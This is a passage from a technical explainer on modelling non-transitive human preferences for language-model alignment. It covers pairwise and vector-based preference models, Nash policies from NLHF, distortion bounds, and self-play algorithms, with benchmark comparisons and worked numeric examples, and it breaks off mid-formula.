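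Letting users adjust the trade-off also doesn't settle conflicts between people. Someone who wants to break into a car can set helpfulness to 100%, and the car's owner has no say. Rame and colleagues endorse personalisation within limits, but people may disagree about the limits as much as about the answers. If everyone has to share one setting, choosing it raises the same questions as choosing a single reward for people who disagree.

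Adjustable weights cannot represent every preference. Once a user fixes the weights, each answer again has a single score, so no setting can represent the preferences of the student whose choices among three emails form a cycle.

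## How can preferences be modelled without scoring each answer?

A preference model can take two answers and output the probability that people prefer one to the other. Because it computes each probability separately, its predictions don't have to follow a ranking. For example, it can predict that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 67% of the time, as in the three-person Condorcet cycle.

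### Reading both answers together

The most direct version is the pairwise preference model, a language model that reads the prompt and both answers as one text. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* suggests starting with a language model that can already follow an instruction to say whether answer 1 or answer 2 is better, then training it on human choices. The training minimises

−log P(y_w ≻ y_l | x),

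which is also the loss for a Bradley-Terry reward, except that the probability comes straight from the model instead of from two scores. Another design, PairRM from 2023, adds a small layer that reads the model's internal state at the end of the text and outputs the preference.

A pairwise model needs a separate evaluation for every pair of answers, which means 2,016 evaluations for 64 answers. Each evaluation also involves more text because it covers two answers instead of one.

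The verdict may also depend on which answer comes first. In most language models, a token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the model can use the first answer when processing the second, but not the reverse. Suppose it gives the polite email a 70% chance of winning when that email comes first and a 60% chance when it comes second. A developer can average these to get 65%, but this doubles the number of evaluations, to 4,032 for 64 answers. Shuffling the order of the answers in the training data reduces the problem, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, say that the outputs remain highly asymmetric. They give no figures. Xu and colleagues measured this position bias only in general-purpose models used as judges.

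### Does it matter who wrote the training answers?

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* claims that pairwise models have another advantage because, in the ideal case, they don't depend on which policy produced the training answers. For each pair, the prediction that minimises the loss is the share of people who prefer the first answer. A pair that appears more often in the data counts for more in the total loss, but its best prediction stays the same. But a Bradley-Terry reward that cannot fit every pair depends on which pairs are most common in the data.

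In the earlier example, judges prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 55% and B to C 95%. If each pair is compared equally often, the fitted reward ranks B first. If the policy that supplies the answers rarely produces C, most comparisons are between A and B, and the fitted reward ranks A first. A pairwise model learns the same three percentages in both cases.

This matters when developers alternate between training a policy and collecting preferences on its new answers. According to the paper, they have to relearn the reward each time because the answers have changed, but they can keep a pairwise model and add the new data to it.

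The ideal case requires unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit them, and it covers only pairs that the data contain. In practice, according to the paper, accuracy still depends on how much data there is around a given pair. If nobody compares C with A, a pairwise model has to extrapolate from similar texts, just as a reward model does. The advantage comes from being able to represent the true preferences exactly, rather than from reading two answers together, so a Bradley-Terry reward model also has it if the preferences really follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

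### Turning answers into vectors

Zhang and colleagues propose the General Preference Model (GPM), which can represent cycles but needs to read each answer only once. A language model turns each answer into a vector, and a fixed formula turns two vectors into a score for the pair. In two dimensions, if y has the vector (a, b) and y' has the vector (a', b'), the score is

s(y ≻ y') = ab' − ba',

and the probability of preferring y is σ(s). In matrix notation, the score is vᵀMv', where the rows of M are (0, 1) and (−1, 0). M is skew-symmetric, which means that flipping it across its diagonal gives −M. As a result, swapping the answers changes only the sign of the score. If y beats y' with probability 0.7, then y' beats y with probability exactly 0.3, so the order of the answers cannot affect the verdict. An answer compared with itself gets a score of 0, or 50%.

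For vectors of length 1, the score is the sine of the angle from y to y', measured anticlockwise. If A is at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°, the angle from each answer to the next is 120°, including from C back to A. All three scores are sin 120° ≈ 0.87, so each answer beats the next with probability σ(0.87) ≈ 0.70.

GPM can make these preferences stronger or weaker by multiplying the score by a number that depends on the prompt. Multiplying by 0.8 gives the 67% majorities of the three-person cycle. Training also divides every score by 0.1, which would turn 70% into 99.98%, so the model can represent nearly unanimous preferences.

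The same formula can also fit preferences that have a consistent order but strengths that Bradley-Terry can't fit. With A at 0°, B at 79° and C at 158°, and scores multiplied by 2.24, the formula predicts that judges prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 90% and A to C 70%. If the vectors can have any length, two dimensions are enough to fit any set of preferences among three answers.

Bradley-Terry is a special case. If every answer has a vector of the form (r(y), 1), the score becomes

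r(y) · 1 − 1 · r(y') = r(y) − r(y').

All the answers then lie on a straight line that does not pass through the origin. A cycle in the plane has to surround the origin, so answers on such a line cannot form one. In training, GPM gives every vector length 1, so a two-dimensional GPM can only approximate Bradley-Terry, by placing the answers on a short arc where the sine is almost proportional to the angle.

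Longer vectors consist of several pairs of coordinates. GPM applies the formula to each pair, multiplies the result by a weight that a small network computes from the prompt, and sums the weighted results. Zhang and colleagues hope that different pairs will capture different aspects of an answer, such as correctness or style. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) rely on this idea in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, where they use a GPM as the reward in on-policy training.

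GPM can represent any table of pairwise preferences if it has enough dimensions. For an even number of answers, it never needs more dimensions than there are answers. Zhang and colleagues use between two and eight. With eight dimensions, 64 answers have 512 coordinates to fit 2,016 probabilities, compared with 63 free scores under Bradley-Terry. GPM is then more flexible than Bradley-Terry but still cannot represent every table of 64 answers. When it cannot represent the true preferences, its best fit again depends on which pairs are in the data.

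GPM processes each answer only once, so 64 answers need 64 evaluations. Scoring all 2,016 pairs from the resulting vectors then takes only a few multiplications per pair. The disadvantage is that GPM never processes two answers together. A pairwise model can compare a step in one mathematical solution with the same step in the other, whereas GPM has to encode everything that might matter in each answer's vector beforehand.

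### Tests of the vector model

Zhang and colleagues tested GPM on cycles using UltraFeedback, which rates each answer separately on four qualities. They looked for sets of three answers that form a cycle when a different quality decides each comparison. For example, A may be more honest than B, B more truthful than C, and C more helpful than A. This produced four datasets with 216 to 363 examples each.

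A GPM based on Gemma-2B, a small language model, predicted 100% of the preferences correctly on all four. Bradley-Terry rewards predicted between 50.0% and 62.9% correctly. Any ranking of three answers gets at least one of the three preferences in a cycle wrong, so no single score could have exceeded 67%. But the test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs, and training made 50 passes through the data. The result confirms that GPM can fit cycles, but not that it can predict them for new prompts. The cycles also come from choosing which quality to judge each pair by, not from anyone's actual preferences among the three answers.

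For ordinary preferences, the researchers trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 pairs from the Skywork collection and tested them on RewardBench, where a model picks the better of two answers. With Gemma-2B, average accuracy was 74.85% for Bradley-Terry and 82.29% for GPM. With Llama-3.1-8B, it was 90.56% and 91.90%. The GPM figures are the best from four vector sizes, but all four beat Bradley-Terry. Most of the improvement on Gemma was in the two chat categories, where accuracy rose by about 12 points, while accuracy on safety fell slightly.

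### A cycle with a clear winner

A two-dimensional GPM cannot represent a cycle of three answers together with a fourth that beats them all. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a geometric argument. Each answer has an angle, and it beats those less than 180° ahead of it. An answer D can therefore beat A, B and C only if all three lie within the same half-circle, where their angles put them in order and they cannot form a cycle. For example, if A, B and C form a cycle at 0°, 120° and 240°, D at 350° beats A and B but loses to C.

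Four dimensions are enough. The first two coordinates can represent the cycle among A, B and C, with D at (0, 0). In the other two, A, B and C are all at (1, 0) and D is at (0, −1). This leaves the cycle unchanged and gives D a score of 1 against each of the others, so D beats each of them 73% of the time.

Huang and colleagues also claim that any fixed number of dimensions fails for some cycles. In their proof, they space the answers evenly around a circle and use the same circle in every pair of coordinates. The scores of any further answer against these then add up to zero, so it cannot beat them all. But the proof rules out a winner only for those particular vectors. The four-dimensional solution works for a cycle of any length, so a single cycle does not make a GPM fail if its vectors can be chosen freely. A fixed number of dimensions does fail for some more complicated patterns, because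 n answers have 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible patterns of majorities, and this number grows faster with n than the number of patterns the vectors can produce.

Their own model, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC), adds an ordinary reward to GPM:

s(y ≻ y') = r(y) − r(y') + vᵀMv'.

The idea comes from a result in game theory that any table of pairwise scores splits in exactly one way into a ranking and a remainder that averages zero for each answer. For example, preferences of 0.9 for A over B, 0.9 for B over C and 0.7 for A over C have log-odds of 2.20, 2.20 and 0.85. An answer's ranking score is its average log-odds against all three answers, including itself, which gives 1.01 for A, 0 for B and −1.01 for C. The ranking accounts for 1.01 of A's lead over B and of B's lead over C, leaving 1.18 of each. For A over C, it predicts 2.03, which is 1.18 too much. The remainder is therefore a pure cycle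 that favours A over B, B over C and C over A by 1.18 each, one third of the 3.55 that the triangle test gave for these preferences.

In HRC, an answer with a high enough reward beats every member of a cycle, because the fixed length of the vectors limits the cyclic part. To test this, Huang and colleagues built artificial data from UltraFeedback with a cycle of three answers and a fourth that beats them all. Accuracy first rose to about 75%, the level a model reaches when it gets the three comparisons with the winner right and guesses the three within the cycle. It then rose towards 100% as the models learned the cycle, except for a two-dimensional GPM, which failed to learn it. HRC learned the winner faster than a four-dimensional GPM and was more accurate at the end.

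The vector part is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero. On real data, the vectors in an HRC based on Gemma-2B averaged (0.13, −0.51), which is more than half the maximum possible length. The vector part therefore probably captures some of the ranking too, and its size doesn't measure how cyclic the preferences are.

The table shows average accuracy in percent. In most categories of RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark, the model has to pick the best of four answers. In the Ties category, several answers are right and all of them should beat the wrong ones. "HRC, 2 + 1" means a two-dimensional vector plus a reward.

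| Base model | Preference model | RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues | RewardBench, Huang and colleagues | RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Bradley-Terry | 74.85 | 79.76 | 55.93 |
| Gemma-2B | GPM, 2 dimensions | 80.33 | 80.99 | 55.32 |
| Gemma-2B | GPM, 4 dimensions | 80.43 | 80.79 | 56.40 |
| Gemma-2B | HRC, 2 + 1 | – | 82.20 | 57.63 |
| Gemma-2B | HRC, 4 + 1 | – | 81.78 | 57.12 |
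| Llama-3.1-8B | Bradley-Terry | 90.56 | 90.46 | 70.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPM, 2 dimensions | 91.37 | 91.14 | 70.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPM, 4 dimensions | 91.60 | 91.08 | 69.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HRC, 2 + 1 | – | 91.84 | 70.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HRC, 4 + 1 | – | 91.99 | 70.67 |

On RewardBench 2, HRC beats the best alternative by 1.23 points with Gemma-2B and by 0.85 points with Llama-3.1-8B.

### Do the gains come from cycles?

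Neither benchmark contains cycles. RewardBench consists of separate pairs, and RewardBench 2 only tests whether right answers beat wrong ones, so a model that gives each answer a single score could get every question right on both. The training data, like most preference data, probably contain few or no cycles. Most of GPM's and HRC's gains on these benchmarks must therefore come from something other than their ability to model cycles.

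Differences in training are a more plausible explanation for the two-dimensional GPM's lead over Bradley-Terry than model size, since a few extra outputs add very little to a model with billions of parameters. When Huang and colleagues retrained the Bradley-Terry model on Gemma-2B, it scored almost five points higher on RewardBench than Zhang and colleagues had reported, and GPM's lead shrank from 5.5 points to 1.2. One reason may be that Huang and colleagues divided scores by 0.1 for every model, whereas Zhang and colleagues tuned this number for GPM and give a Bradley-Terry loss without it. On RewardBench 2, the two-dimensional GPM did no better than Bradley-Terry with either base model.

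HRC's lead is small compared with the effect of minor design choices. Huang and colleagues removed the limit on the reward, the fixed vector length or the prompt-dependent weights from four versions of HRC. Average accuracy fell by as much as 1.14 points and rose by as much as 0.58, with 3 of the 12 removals improving it. On Ties, which they cite as evidence that HRC handles complex preferences, HRC leads by 74.51% to 73.53% with Llama-3.1-8B. If Ties has 102 questions, which would fit these percentages, the difference is one question.

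HRC's advantage over GPM also can't come from representing more cycles. Apart from the limits on vector length, the 2 + 1 version is a special case of a four-dimensional GPM, with r(y) and 1 as two of the coordinates. Yet it scores more than a point higher on RewardBench 2 with both base models. HRC adds a direct way to rank answers, which is the only thing these benchmarks test.

A fairer comparison would give a Bradley-Terry model the same extra outputs and prompt-dependent weights as GPM, but add everything up into one score per answer. If this model did as well, the ability to represent cycles would not explain GPM's gains. To test whether that ability helps with real preferences, researchers would need people to judge all three pairs among three answers to new prompts. If 8% of triples formed cycles, about GPT-4-Turbo's highest rate in Xu and colleagues' table, the best single score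 would get one comparison wrong in each of those triples and could get all the others right. Its accuracy would then be about 97%, so a model that represents every cycle could gain fewer than three percentage points.

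## What is a Nash policy and what does it guarantee?

A preference model predicts how often people prefer one answer to another. If its predictions form a cycle, there may be no best answer for training to aim at. Training can instead aim for a Nash policy, whose answers people prefer at least half the time, on average, to those of any other policy.

### A game between two policies

Suppose two policies, π and π', answer the same prompt, and a randomly chosen judge picks the better answer. The payoff for π is its win rate,

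P(π ≻ π') = E[P(y ≻ y' | x)],

where the average runs over prompts x, answers y from π and answers y' from π'. The payoff for π' is 1 − P(π ≻ π'), so one policy gains exactly what the other loses. A Nash policy π* has the highest possible win rate against its worst opponent:

π* = argmax over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π').

A Nash policy guarantees a win rate of one half because the game is symmetric. Every policy wins half the time against itself. An opponent can copy any policy, so no policy can guarantee more than half. Likewise, an opponent that commits to a policy first cannot hold the other player below half, because that player can copy that policy. By the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, the most a player can guarantee equals the least to which an opponent can hold that player, so both are one half.

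The theorem requires policies that can choose at random. In the three-person Condorcet cycle, a policy that always gives A loses 67% of the time to one that always gives C. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins 50% of the time against any opponent. Against an opponent that always gives A, it wins 50% of the time when it also gives A, 33% when it gives B and 67% when it gives C, which averages to 50%. The average is the same against an opponent that always gives B or always gives C, and therefore also against one that mixes answers.

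The game scores a policy by how often it wins, regardless of the margin. Suppose Bradley-Terry scores describe the judges' preferences perfectly. One policy always gives answers with a score of 1, while another scores 10 on 30% of prompts and 0 on the rest. The second has a higher average score, 3 instead of 1, but the first wins 51% of comparisons. If these were the only two policies a developer could train, maximising the average reward would select the second, while the Nash policy would be the first.

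For language models, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* adds a KL penalty for each player, which changes the payoff to

P(π ≻ π') − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

This game has exactly one equilibrium. By the same symmetry argument, the equilibrium policy still wins at least half the time against any opponent that stays as close to π_ref as it does. An opponent that strays further can win more often. The equilibrium also satisfies

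π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(P(y ≻ π* | x)/τ),

where P(y ≻ π* | x) is the win rate of answer y against the policy itself. This is the solution from ordinary RLHF with a win rate in place of the reward. The difference is that this "reward" changes whenever the policy changes, so nobody can compute it once and then maximise it.

### From voting to language models

Voting theorists call this solution a "maximal lottery", a rule for elections that may have no Condorcet winner. The rule draws the winner at random, with probabilities chosen so that no candidate would beat the drawn one more than half the time on average. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, credit the idea to Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984.

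The payoff in a maximal lottery is usually the margin, the share of voters who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. The margin equals 2P(x ≻ y) − 1, so using it as the payoff gives the same solutions as using win rates. In 2023, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, by a team mostly at Google DeepMind, replaced the lottery over candidates with a policy over answers, and the counted votes with a learned preference model.

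### Three types of people

An example from the same paper compares a Nash policy with reward maximisation, using three answers (A, B and C) and three types of people. Type 1 always prefers B to A, type 2 always prefers A to C, and type 3 always prefers C to B. On the other pairs, each type chooses at random. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and types 2 and 3 make up 1/3 + ε/2 each.

With ε = 0.03, the population prefers B to A 65.2% of the time, A to C 67.4% and C to B 67.4%, so the preferences form a cycle. In a cycle of three answers, the Nash policy gives each answer a probability proportional to how far the preference between the other two exceeds 50%. The weights are 17.4 for A, 17.4 for B and 15.2 for C, which give probabilities of about 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. A's losses to B then cancel its gains against C, since 0.348 × 15.2 = 0.304 × 17.4. Gains and losses also cancel for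 B and for C, so no single answer beats the mixture.

A reward model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair ranks the answers by the sum of their win rates. A beats B 34.8% of the time and C 67.4% of the time, so its sum is 1.02, compared with 1.00 for C and 0.98 for B. Maximising the reward without a KL penalty therefore produces a policy that always gives A. If ε changes from slightly above zero to slightly below it, the policy switches to always giving B, while the Nash probabilities barely change.

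However, the smooth response depends on the cycle. With only two answers, a Nash policy also switches completely from one to the other when support for the first falls from 51% to 49%.

This example also includes people whose preferences no set of scores can explain. Type 1 always prefers B to A, but is indifferent between A and C and between C and B. Since type 1 doesn't prefer B to C, B isn't its clear favourite, but the paper describes each answer as the favourite of one type and concludes that the Nash policy reflects the diversity of preferences better.

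When each person's preferences are consistent, the Nash probabilities can still differ noticeably from the answers' popularity. Suppose 40% of people rank the answers A, B, C, 30% rank them B, C, A and 30% rank them C, A, B. Then 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. The Nash policy gives A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%. B and C are each the favourite of 30% of people, but the policy gives C twice as often as B.

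### When does a Nash policy give only one answer?

A Nash policy always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one. Suppose a majority prefers A to each other answer when the two are compared. A policy that sometimes gives another answer would win less than half the time against a policy that always gives A, so it cannot be a Nash policy. In the earlier colour example, reward training picks red, while a Nash policy always gives blue, the majority's favourite.

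Without a Condorcet winner, every answer loses to some other answer, so a Nash policy has to mix answers. If there are no ties, it mixes at least three, because if it mixed only two, the one that beats the other would also beat the mixture. Liu and colleagues prove that a Nash policy uses only answers from the Smith set, the smallest group of answers in which each member beats every answer outside the group.

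The Nash policy can give zero probability to an answer in the Smith set. In one of their examples, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 to 1, while a fourth answer, D, beats A but loses to B and C by the same margins. All four belong to the Smith set, but the Nash policy is an even mixture of A, B and C. It never gives D, which wins only 44% of the time against that mixture.

How often should we expect mixing? Under their Luce model, in which each of m labellers draws a random ranking of n answers, the probability of a Condorcet winner shrinks roughly in proportion to

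n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

apart from logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. With three labellers, this is 1/√n, so a hundred times as many answers make a Condorcet winner about ten times rarer. With an even number of labellers, it is 1/n. This holds even if one answer has a much larger weight than the others, provided that the ratio between weights stays bounded as n grows. Liu and colleagues conclude that Nash policies will usually give varied answers.

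That conclusion needs two qualifications. First, the rate describes very large n. With three labellers and equal weights, the theorem's explicit upper bound drops below 100% only at about 10³⁰ answers, although the paper's simulations follow the predicted rate with far fewer. Second, the probability starts high, at 17/18 (about 94%) with three answers, three labellers and equal weights.

Like the theorem on cycles, the result concerns the majorities of small panels. In the whole population under the Luce model, the answer with the largest weight is the Condorcet winner if the weights differ, so a Nash policy always gives that answer, as reward maximisation does. Mixing becomes common only if the population itself has cycles or the preference model learns the accidental majorities of small panels.

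### How accurate must the preference model be?

The guarantee about Condorcet winners holds despite large errors in the estimated probabilities, as long as the errors don't move a probability across one half. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the payoff P(y ≻ y') with Ψ(P(y ≻ y')), where Ψ can be almost any function. It proves that the game always selects the Condorcet winner if and only if Ψ maps every probability below one half to less than Ψ(1/2) and every probability above one half to at least Ψ(1/2). The guarantee therefore still holds if a preference model turns a 53% preference into 80%, but turning it into 49% may change the winner.

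To keep the policy within the Smith set, a Ψ that is continuous at one half must also satisfy Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2), which makes the game symmetric. A pairwise model whose output depends on the order of the answers can break this symmetry, and the trained policy may then give answers that every member of the Smith set beats. Averaging the model's preferences over both orders, or using a skew-symmetric formula like the one in the General Preference Model, restores the symmetry.

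Log-odds also meet both conditions. If the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds are differences between rewards, and the game amounts to ordinary reward maximisation. Using log-odds as payoffs therefore extends RLHF to preferences that no reward function fits.

### How much average utility can be lost?

A policy can win comparisons without making people better off. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much the two can differ. In their model, each user has a utility u between 0 and 1 for every answer and picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β sets how strongly utilities determine choices. With β = 5, a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99.3% of cases.

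The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could reach, divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that the method may deliver only a third of what was possible. With unlimited comparisons, the distortion of a Nash policy is at most

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

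This is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.53 for β = 5 and 5.0 for β = 10.

The proof relies on the shape of the logistic curve, which is steepest at zero and flatter further out. For β = 5, this shape implies that

P(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ 1.25 · u(x) − 0.493 · u(y)

for every user. The coefficient 1.25 is β times the curve's steepest slope, and 0.493 is how far σ(5) exceeds one half. Since both sides can be averaged over users and answers, the inequality also holds for the average utilities of two policies. Now let x come from the Nash policy and y from the policy with the highest average utility. The left side is at least zero, because a Nash policy wins at least half the time against any opponent. The best average utility is therefore at most 1.25/0.493 = 2.53 times that of the Nash policy.

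No method can guarantee a lower distortion if each user makes only one comparison and there are many answers. For example, suppose β = 5 and 2.5% of users value one answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining users value that answer at 0 and all others at 0.01. The few strong preferences and the many weak ones cancel out, so users choose each answer half the time in every comparison. The first answer's average value is 2.53 times that of any other, but nothing in the data distinguishes it from the rest.

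Reward-based training has weaker guarantees. For large β, the bounds are approximately as follows:

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash policy | β/2 | β/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | between β and β²/4 | at least exponential in β |
| Best possible with one comparison per user | β/2 | β/2 |

The exponential loss arises when the answers in the comparison data differ from those that the policy can give. For example, let β = 5 and suppose 97.5% of users value answer A at 0.2, B at 0 and C at 1, while the other 2.5% value B at 1 and A and C at 0. C easily beats both A and B, but B wins slightly more often against C (3.1%) than A does (3.0%). If almost every comparison in the data includes C, the reward model scores B above A. Suppose also that the reference policy almost never gives C, and the KL limit stops the trained policy from giving it much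 more often. RLHF then moves the policy towards B, which has an average utility of 0.025, instead of A, which has 0.195. A Nash policy moves towards A, because users prefer A to B 71% of the time.

This case requires a large mismatch between the data and the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers come from the reference policy itself. RLHF's distortion can even be unlimited for a fixed β if the two answers in a comparison are not chosen independently.

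Even the best attainable guarantee allows serious mistakes. In the example where 60% of people prefer A by 2 points and 40% prefer B by 8, people choose A in 53% of comparisons, so a Nash policy always gives A, as reward maximisation does. If we set β = 8 and value each group's less preferred answer at 0, A has an average utility of 0.15 and B has 0.40. The policy therefore gives the answer with the lower average utility, and the ratio of 2.7 is within the bound of 4.0 for β = 8.

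The ratio also depends on an arbitrary zero point. If the larger group valued A at 1 instead of 0.25 and B at 0.75 instead of 0, it would make the same choices, but the ratio would fall from 2.7 to 1.4. Distortion is therefore more useful for comparing methods than for estimating how much utility a real population loses.

### Minorities and exact shares

When 51% of people prefer A and 49% prefer B, a Nash policy without a KL penalty never gives B. If there is a Condorcet winner, it always gives that answer, however large the minority that prefers another. A developer may instead want preference matching, in which the policy gives each answer with probability proportional to exp(r(x,y)), where r(x,y) is the reward, so that a 51 to 49 split among people produces a 51 to 49 split among answers.

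Shi and colleagues prove that no practical choice of payoffs makes the target policy the game's only solution for every possible target. They assume that the payoff for two different answers is a smooth function of the ratio between their target probabilities, since under Bradley-Terry that ratio is all we can learn from comparing them. They also assume that the payoff for two identical answers is a constant and that neither payoff depends on the number of possible answers.

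The last condition is essential, because a solution exists if the payoff may depend on the number of answers n. In that solution, when the first player gives y and the second gives y', the first player receives −π_target(y')/π_target(y), plus n if the two answers are identical. If the first player follows the target policy, these two terms cancel on average against any opponent. But for a language model, n is the number of possible texts, which is extremely large and unknown.

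The theorem covers games without a KL penalty, and adding one is another way to get preference matching. Koriyama and Liang note that if the payoffs are differences between scores, the penalised game has the same solution as RLHF. If the payoffs are log-odds, τ = 1 and the reference policy gives every answer equal probability, that solution is exactly the preference-matching policy. Real reference policies are far from uniform, so ordinary training doesn't produce this match.

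### Is randomness a benefit?

In the three-person cycle, an even mixture gives each person their best, middle and worst answer equally often, while always giving A favours the person who likes A best. The mixture is fairer over many uses, but both policies have the same average utility if everyone values a first choice at 2 points, a second at 1 and a third at 0.

That argument works for matters of taste. It fails when the cycle comes from judges' mistakes about a factual question, because the mixture then includes wrong answers, and when one bad answer does lasting harm, as in the locked car example. A Nash policy depends only on the preference probabilities, so it doesn't account for these differences.

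The game also assumes an opponent that a chatbot's user never meets. Koriyama and Liang object that a worst-case opponent makes the objective more pessimistic than reward maximisation. In the earlier example, judges prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 55% and B to C 95%. A Nash policy always gives A, which no answer beats. But against an opponent that gives all three answers equally often, A wins only 53% of the time, while B wins 63%. If the realistic opponent is like this one, guarding against the worst opponent lowers the win rate by 10 percentage points.

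### Changing the order of play

The two players in the Nash game choose at the same time, whereas in a Stackelberg game a leader moves first and a follower responds. Koriyama and Liang cite two papers from 2026, by Pásztor and colleagues and by Chu and colleagues, that apply Stackelberg games to alignment.

If the follower sees the leader's actual answer, the leader gains nothing by randomizing. In the population where 40%, 30% and 30% of people hold the three rankings, A loses to C 60% of the time, while B loses to A and C loses to B 70% of the time. The leader should therefore always give A, and the follower then gives C. This produces one definite answer and a way to improve on it, but the leader's guaranteed win rate is only 40%, compared with 50% for a Nash policy.

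Koriyama and Liang themselves propose a method from June 2026 that does without an opponent. It starts with an answer y from the reference policy and repeatedly replaces it with a new answer y', drawn with probability proportional to

π_ref(y' | x) · exp(U(y,y')),

where U(y,y') is large if people prefer y' to y. The result is a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current state. The trained policy should match the chain's long-run distribution.

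In the three-person cycle, suppose U is log-odds and the reference policy gives all answers equally often. From A, the chain has a 57% chance of moving to C, which beats A, a 29% chance of staying at A and a 14% chance of moving to B. In the long run, it spends a third of its time on each answer, as a Nash policy would. With two answers and a 51 to 49 split, it spends 51% of its time on the more popular answer and the rest on the one the minority prefers.

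The chain settles quickly when separate scores nearly fit the preferences. For the three-person cycle, each step provably removes at least 31% of the remaining distance to the long-run distribution. If separate scores fit exactly, the chain, the penalised Nash game and RLHF all lead to the same policy. If they nearly fit, the chain's first step approximately reproduces RLHF, and the second adds most of the correction for cyclic preferences. Koriyama and Liang infer that two rounds may give most of the benefit when training is expensive.

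### Separate win rates for separate criteria

A single preference probability does not show the reasons for a choice. In 2020, Bhatia and colleagues proposed the Blackwell winner, which is defined using a separate win rate for each criterion. The developer specifies a set of acceptable win-rate combinations, such as at least 50% on both courtesy and honesty. The Blackwell winner is the policy whose win rates stay closest to that set against the opponent that pushes them farthest from it.

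The ordinary Nash guarantee can always be met, but winning 50% on every criterion may be impossible. The student's three emails rank A, B, C on courtesy, B, C, A on brevity and C, A, B on honesty. To win 50% against A on courtesy, a policy must always give A, but to win 50% against B on brevity, it must always give B. If the developer measures distance by the largest shortfall, the Blackwell winner gives each email a third of the time, yet it wins only 17% against A on courtesy. The method exposes this conflict, but the developer has to decide which combinations of win rates are acceptable and how to measure the distance from them.

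### Offering several answers

Cai and Zheng (January 2026) study a model that offers each user k answers to choose from instead of one. They prove that, against any rival policy that gives a single answer, the model can guarantee that a user will like at least one of its answers as much as the rival's with probability k/(k + 1), and that no higher guarantee is possible. This is 50% for one answer, 67% for two, 80% for four and 90% for nine.

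The guarantee comes from a game in which k + 1 players each give one answer and the user picks a favourite. If all players use the same equilibrium policy, each wins with probability 1/(k + 1), and none can gain by switching to another policy. A rival that faces k answers from the equilibrium policy therefore wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. Because k independent samples from one policy are enough, developers don't need a model that writes several answers together.

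The equilibrium of the larger game depends on its payoffs. Cai and Zheng note that if each player instead receives its average win rate in separate comparisons with the others, the ordinary Nash policy is still an equilibrium. Sampling that policy several times may add nothing. If 51% of people like A best and 49% like B best, every sample is A, and a rival that gives B still wins 49% of the time. Cai and Zheng's policy for four answers has to include any answer that more than 20% of people like best.

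The drawback is that someone has to choose among the answers. A user can read four short emails, but not four long reports. Each further answer also improves the guarantee less than the previous one. Cai and Zheng suggest that a small model could predict the user's choice from past interactions, but this would again require learning individual preferences.

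## How is a Nash policy computed for a language model?

Most algorithms search for a Nash policy through self-play, because an answer's win rate against the policy changes with every update. The policy generates answers, a judge compares them, and an update makes the winning answers more likely. If the judge's preferences contain a Condorcet cycle, the simplest version of this process can move away from the Nash policy, even when every win rate is exact. The algorithms differ mainly in how they prevent this and how they estimate win rates.

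### The basic self-play step

Let P(y ≻ π_t) be the win rate of answer y against the current policy π_t, leaving out the prompt x to keep the formulas short. The basic step multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows with its win rate:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)).

The new policy maximises P(π ≻ π_t) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_t), so a small step size η keeps it close to the old policy, π_t. Game theorists call this the multiplicative weights update, which is a form of mirror descent.

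Suppose judges always prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The Nash policy then gives each answer a third of the time. If the current policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, their win rates against that policy are 0.55, 0.35 and 0.60. With η = 1, the step changes the probabilities to 0.52, 0.26 and 0.22. The distance from the Nash policy, measured as KL(π* ‖ π_t), rises from 0.070 to 0.075.

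The same thing happens at every step. The change in the distance equals

log E[exp(η P(y ≻ π_t))] − η P(π* ≻ π_t),

where y comes from π_t. In this cycle, the Nash policy wins exactly half the time against any opponent, so the second term is η/2. The first term is at least η/2, because the average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average, and a policy's average win rate against itself is one half. The policy therefore circles the Nash policy in a widening loop. While A is common, C gains; once C is common, B gains; and then A gains again.

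Yet each new policy beats the one before it, winning 51% of their comparisons in the example. A win rate above 50% against earlier versions is therefore not evidence that training is getting closer to the Nash policy.

The average of all the policies behaves much better. Let π̄ be a mixture that picks one of the policies π_1 to π_T at random for each prompt. A rival's win rate against π̄ is the average of its win rates against the individual policies. Mirror descent guarantees that no fixed rival does much better against this sequence than the policies themselves did, and each of them won half the time against itself. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, give a bound under which no rival wins against π̄ more often than

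1/2 + 2√(D/T),

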